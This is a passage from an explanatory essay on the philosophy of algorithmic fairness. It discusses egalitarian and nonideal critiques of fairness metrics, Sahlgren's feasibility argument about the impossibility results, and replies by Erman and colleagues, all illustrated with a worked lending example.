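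Relational equality does not imply any statistical criterion, although a large gap in loans between groups A and B can be evidence of a hierarchy, or can help create one if people in B end up renting their homes from people in A. Kong offers no strict metric for representational harm. An investigator would have to learn about the groups' history, how people understand the lender's practices, and whether applicants can contest a decision. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, also traces the usual metrics to distributive ideals and turns to feminist political philosophy for an alternative.

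### Must everyone accept an egalitarian account of bias?

All these theories assume that some form of equality matters. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias*, published in *Bioethics* in 2025, objects to accounts of bias that rely on this assumption. When activists or officials call an algorithm biased, they are usually also demanding that someone fix it, compensate its victims or restrict its use. According to the article, they must be able to justify such demands publicly, which is usually understood to mean giving reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. But the dominant accounts of bias presuppose an egalitarian theory of justice, and they presuppose that any action that contributes causally to an unjust situation is wrong. Reasonable people reject both assumptions, so the article concludes that it is wrong to impose these accounts on them.

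The objection works against some egalitarian demands. Not everyone accepts that society must compensate people for bad luck, or that banks must lend to every group at the same rate. The assumption about causal contribution is also too strong. When the lender refuses a loan that would have ruined the applicant, it may add to inequality between the groups without wronging anyone. Egalitarians can give up this assumption and still hold that society should do something about the inequality.

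Their best answer is that many complaints about bias require only a much weaker premise. In a passage quoted in Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Richard Arneson says that egalitarian doctrines tend to rest on the idea that all persons have equal fundamental worth. Defenders of public justification can hardly reject this idea, since they usually hold that people are owed acceptable reasons because they are free and equal citizens. If people have equal worth, the guarantor rule is wrong, and so is a lender's practice of examining the finances of everyone in A and ignoring those of everyone in B.

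Whoever uses the algorithm also has a duty to justify that use, including the choice to keep an existing tool in place. A court that relies on a risk score to keep someone in prison imposes far more on that person than a critic imposes on the court by calling the score biased.

Another response is to narrow what counts as unfairness. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice and argues that the fairness of a computational procedure rests on a single formal criterion. Sahlgren made a similar distinction in 2020, when he interpreted ProPublica's complaint as a demand for redistribution. On this view, the 30 people in B who would have repaid with A's advantages may have a claim against their society, but not a complaint that the lender's procedure is unfair. The distinction is harder to maintain when the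 state runs the model, because the institution that rejects them may also be responsible for the bad schools.

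## 2022 to 2025: injustice, feasibility and the impossibility results

A lender can test its model for fairness without asking why group B's repayment rate is lower. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton attributed this omission to the field's general method. Rawls had divided the theory of justice into ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society, assuming that conditions are favourable and nearly everyone complies. Nonideal theory concerns what people should do when others break the rules and past injustice still has effects. Fazelpour and Lipton argued that most work on fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale, because it judges a model by how far it departs from what we would see in a fair world.

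### The charge against fair machine learning

Researchers usually start from an idea of a fair result, for example that group membership should make no difference. They turn this idea into a metric for how far two groups are from parity, then adjust the data, the learning algorithm or the thresholds to shrink the gap.

Fazelpour and Lipton object that this method overlooks some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case, passes any test of parity between groups but still violates the defendants' right to due process.

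The method also ignores causes. If the lender approves fewer people in B, the cause may be poverty or bad records. These call for different remedies, but the metric has the same value in both cases. Closing a gap without knowing its cause can make things worse. In an example Fazelpour and Lipton borrow from Elizabeth Anderson, someone who pictures a just society as one that ignores race may want to end affirmative action now, which would block a remedy for past discrimination.

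Fazelpour and Lipton's last objection, about responsibility, is that a theory which assumes everyone complies gives the lender no guidance about what it owes people in B after schools and employers have failed them. They would start from the complaints of the people affected, look for the causes, and then work out who should act. They would treat ideals as hypotheses about solutions and revise them if the solutions fail.

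### What Sahlgren accepts and rejects

In his 2022 abstract, *What's (Not) Ideal about Fair Machine Learning?*, Sahlgren reviews such criticisms but does not say whether he accepts them. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, he accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that the standard methods use a fairness criterion as both the measure and the goal, and that the criteria do not account for how a disparity arose. He also agrees that the methods leave decision-makers' responsibilities unclear when others fail to comply. He then outlines six nonideal approaches, which the lender could apply as follows.

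| Approach | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Negativist | Remove a recognizable wrong, such as ignoring evidence about people in B, without first defining a perfectly fair model |
| Comparativist | Rank the models it could really build and use the best one |
| Transitional | Treat a criterion as a long-term target and take acceptable steps towards it |
| Upstream | Find out how past injustice shaped B's finances and the lender's records, and help to repair it |
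| Downstream | Check what follows a prediction, such as whether loan officers override the scores more often for B |
| Partial compliance | Plan for other lenders, schools and employers not doing their share |

The comparativist approach comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued that people can rank real societies without knowing what a perfect one would be like. Even knowing the ideal may not help much, because two options can fall short of it in different respects. For example, a lender may be able to satisfy either separation or sufficiency, but not both.

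The usual criteria do not address what a lender owes under partial compliance. If a rival bank unjustly turns away people in B, our lender might have to do only its own share, or take on the rival's share as well. On a third view, the rival's failure cancels the lender's duty. Sahlgren takes these options from the political theorist Richard North and does not choose between them.

Sahlgren thinks the field should keep its more ideal methods. Physicists imagine frictionless surfaces to isolate the effect they want to study, and researchers can study a model in isolation for similar reasons. Fazelpour and Lipton say the purpose of fairness tools is to make just decisions in an unjust world. Sahlgren replies that fairness research has more varied aims, and that some of it only tries to explain what fairness in prediction is. He follows the political theorists Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska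 in treating ideal and nonideal theory as the ends of a continuum. For example, a theory can be realistic about past injustice and still assume that loan officers follow the rules.

Sahlgren also denies that the field's vagueness and omissions come from ideal theorizing, since a nonideal theory could just as easily be vague or leave out important parts of justice. This is a good answer to the parole example, because the judge would violate an ideal of fairness that included due process. It does not answer the objection about causes, because even a complete description of a fair loan market would not explain why so few people in B can repay. But Sahlgren accepts that objection, so his disagreement with Fazelpour and Lipton is narrower than it first looks.

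A harder problem comes from Sahlgren's 2023 workshop paper, where he argues that a fairness metric can guide people only if it has a threshold for permissible unfairness. He adds that a framework with several goals also needs a rule for settling conflicts between them. His six approaches have no such rule. A comparativist lender might choose the model with the best results today, while a transitional lender might accept worse results now to help B later. Sahlgren answers that the approaches serve different aims and that people can combine them, but a lender who combines these two still doesn't know which model to choose.

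### Who thinks fairness is impossible?

The transitional approach makes sense only if its target can eventually be reached. Sahlgren took up that question in *What’s Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, which begins by identifying three disagreements underlying the debate about the impossibility results. According to the article, these disagreements have led people to widely different conclusions about whether fair prediction is feasible.

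The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that the impossibility results pose a dilemma, because he thinks only calibration could be necessary for fairness. In his thought experiment, people in two rooms hold coins with known biases, and a model uses each coin's bias to predict whether it will land heads or tails. Suppose half the coins in room A land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, while in room B the figures are 60% and 40%. The scores are calibrated and the model could hardly treat anyone better, but its false positive rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reply that this model needs data only about the person's own coin, whereas most machine learning makes predictions about one person from data about others. They conclude that the example does not settle whether the other criteria are necessary for most machine learning.

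In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead rejects calibration, arguing that people do not regard a lack of it as unfair bias in ordinary hiring and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. A lender who agreed with him could equalize error rates without worrying that an approval meant something different in each group.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green argues that the problem comes from looking at a decision procedure in isolation, an approach he calls "formal" fairness. He proposes a "substantive" alternative that also considers the social hierarchies behind a disparity and the consequences of the decision. For example, a court could reduce the harm that follows from a high-risk score, as well as trying to improve the score. Green has continued this work in a 2026 book.

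Sahlgren's position is closest to Green's, since both look for a solution outside the model. But Sahlgren keeps the two criteria and asks whether they can be met together. He calls both plausible conditions for fairness between groups. In 2020, by contrast, he regarded the demand for equal error rates in COMPAS as a disguised demand for redistribution.

### Hard and soft constraints

Sahlgren's argument relies on the idea of feasibility from political philosophy. A goal can be logically possible and still too far-fetched to guide anyone, so philosophers also ask what constrains it. As Erman and colleagues explain in their reply to him, hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, cannot be lifted. Soft constraints, such as institutions, culture, economic conditions and people's motivation, make a goal less likely to be achieved but can change. For instance, a plan to raise taxes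 on the rich may fail because people evade them, but evasion is a soft constraint because people can change their behaviour.

The impossibility proofs are hard constraints, but they do not imply that base rates must differ. No law of logic or nature keeps group B's repayment rate at 20%. The rate depends on things like wages and schools, so unequal base rates are a soft constraint. (The other way out would be perfect prediction, which Erman and colleagues say Sahlgren does not discuss, presumably because it is unattainable in nearly any real application.)

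He gives two reasons for thinking that groups could have equal or nearly equal base rates. The first is that a model does not have to cover everybody. Developers tend to prefer general models, but such base rates are more likely within a restricted population. A credit union in one town, for example, has to deal only with the differences between groups in that town, whereas a national bank has to deal with those across the country.

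The other reason is that what is feasible can change over time. Philosophers call a goal synchronically feasible if people can reach it now, and diachronically feasible if they can make it reachable later. Sahlgren thinks much of the debate considers only the present. Governments, companies and other groups could act together to reduce the inequalities that affect a local decision, and a later model would then learn from a more equal population. He calls his argument "cautiously optimistic" and concludes that fairness can become possible, but he doesn't predict that it will.

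### The lender over time

Suppose better schools and more secure jobs gradually raise the share of people in B who would repay, while the lender's false positive and false negative rates both stay at 20%.

| | B now | B later | B at the end | A throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Approved, would repay | 16 | 28 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved, would not repay | 16 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
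| Share of approved who repay | 50% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of refused who would repay | 6% | 12% | 20% | 20% |

Separation holds at every stage, because the error rates never change. Sufficiency holds only at the end, when approvals are as likely to be correct in one group as in the other, and so are refusals. Statistical parity also holds then, since the lender approves 50 people in each group.

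The difference in error rates shrinks as the base rates converge. Suppose that, from the start, the lender wanted 80% of the borrowers it approved in B to repay, without approving fewer of the people who would repay. It could then approve only 5% of the people in B who would default, compared with 20% in A, according to an equation that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) takes from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. At the halfway stage, with a base rate of 35% in B, the figure would be 11%. The lender would need a much more accurate model for B in either case. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the more general result that the more base rates differ, the less fair a model can be if it keeps the same predictive signal.

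Exact equality may also matter less than the proofs suggest. *Embracing Contradiction* describes a study of 18 real-world datasets in which Bell and colleagues found that the trade-offs are often smaller in practice than the impossibility results imply. If a lender can come close to meeting both criteria now, it has less reason to wait for equal base rates, though the reasons for improving schools and jobs in B remain.

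The example's most important assumption is that the error rates stay fixed and equal. When people's circumstances change, the old signs of who will repay may stop working, and the lender will have to retrain its model. Hedden's coins show that equal base rates are not enough. In the version above, the expected number of heads is ten out of 20 coins in each room, but the model predicts them much better in room A, so neither separation nor sufficiency holds for its heads-or-tails predictions. The lender would need equally useful information about both groups.

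The rise must also happen in people's lives, not only in the data. Developers can make base rates look equal by resampling, which changes how often different cases appear in the training data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this with hiring data. The results appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

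A lender could even change who actually applies without helping anyone. If it discouraged 60 of the 80 people in B who would default from applying, 20 of the remaining 40 would repay, and the base rate among applicants would be 50%. Base rates could also become equal because A got worse. If a recession cut A's repayment rate to 20%, the lender would satisfy both criteria with 32 loans in each group. Few people would call this progress, and the case is a version of the levelling-down objection. Sahlgren's proposal avoids these cases as long as the aim is to eliminate unjust inequalities, but it then relies on a theory of justice to identify them, because the two criteria cannot.

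### The exchange with Erman, Furendal and Möller

Erman and colleagues welcome the idea of feasibility but complain that Sahlgren says "very little" about what the field gains from it in general. Sahlgren replied in the four-page *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). His earlier papers also bear on each of their main objections.

They point out that people can meet even very demanding ideals if the setting is small enough. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in B live in a prosperous neighbourhood and 80 in a poor one, and 10 people in each would repay. If the lender uses its model only in the prosperous neighbourhood, B's base rate there is 50% and both criteria can hold. The 80 people in the poor neighbourhood are no better off, and may have lost their chance of a loan.

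The objection is strong against merely choosing a convenient population, but weaker against Sahlgren's full proposal, since *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* calls for collective efforts to eliminate the inequalities that affect local decisions. Even a small town would achieve something by raising repayment in the poor neighbourhood. But the lender might do more good with a model that covers the whole region and violates one criterion. Erman and colleagues themselves say that some inequality in base rates may be acceptable if it allows wider use.

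Erman and colleagues also argue that feasibility cannot determine which inequalities matter. Unequal base rates between men and women seem important, but those between people with different shoe sizes probably are not. Feasibility also cannot determine what a lender should do when equal base rates are not achievable. An unequal model may still be more just than the alternatives, such as prejudiced loan officers. The right principle may also depend on the practice. They think merit should play a major role in appointing a professor, but perhaps a smaller one in choosing a leader for a family business.

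Sahlgren had conceded much of this before Erman and colleagues wrote. In his 2023 paper, he notes that fairness metrics are "anonymous": they don't specify which groups to compare, so the lender needs a substantive view of fairness to choose them. A relational egalitarian, for instance, would look for groups that others dominate or treat as inferior. His comparativist approach, which is meant for choosing a second-best option, likewise needs a standard for ranking the options, and he does not supply one. Erman and colleagues are therefore right about the limits of feasibility, though Sahlgren never claimed that feasibility could replace a theory of justice.

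They also warn that people who recommend only feasible principles will become too conservative, since ending slavery and giving women the vote once seemed impossible. This warning applies less to Sahlgren, who uses feasibility to show that a goal many people have dismissed may be within reach.

Their objection about time is harder to answer. "Diachronic" can refer to anything from next year's data to a distant future, and Erman and colleagues say Sahlgren's two categories hide these differences. Politics makes the timing even less certain, because reforms depend on institutions in which people have conflicting interests and cannot foresee the long-term results. The lender might reasonably accept a temporary violation of sufficiency if B's base rate will reach 50% in three years, but if it will take 60 years, most of today's applicants will never benefit.

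The transitional approach in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* at least makes this drawback visible. Sahlgren says each step must balance benefits and drawbacks acceptably, and he cites evidence that reducing a disparity can later harm the group it first helped. Extra loans could do this in B if many borrowers defaulted and then found it harder to get credit. But he does not specify how much one generation may lose to benefit the next, and the lender still has to decide which criterion to violate for this year's applicants.
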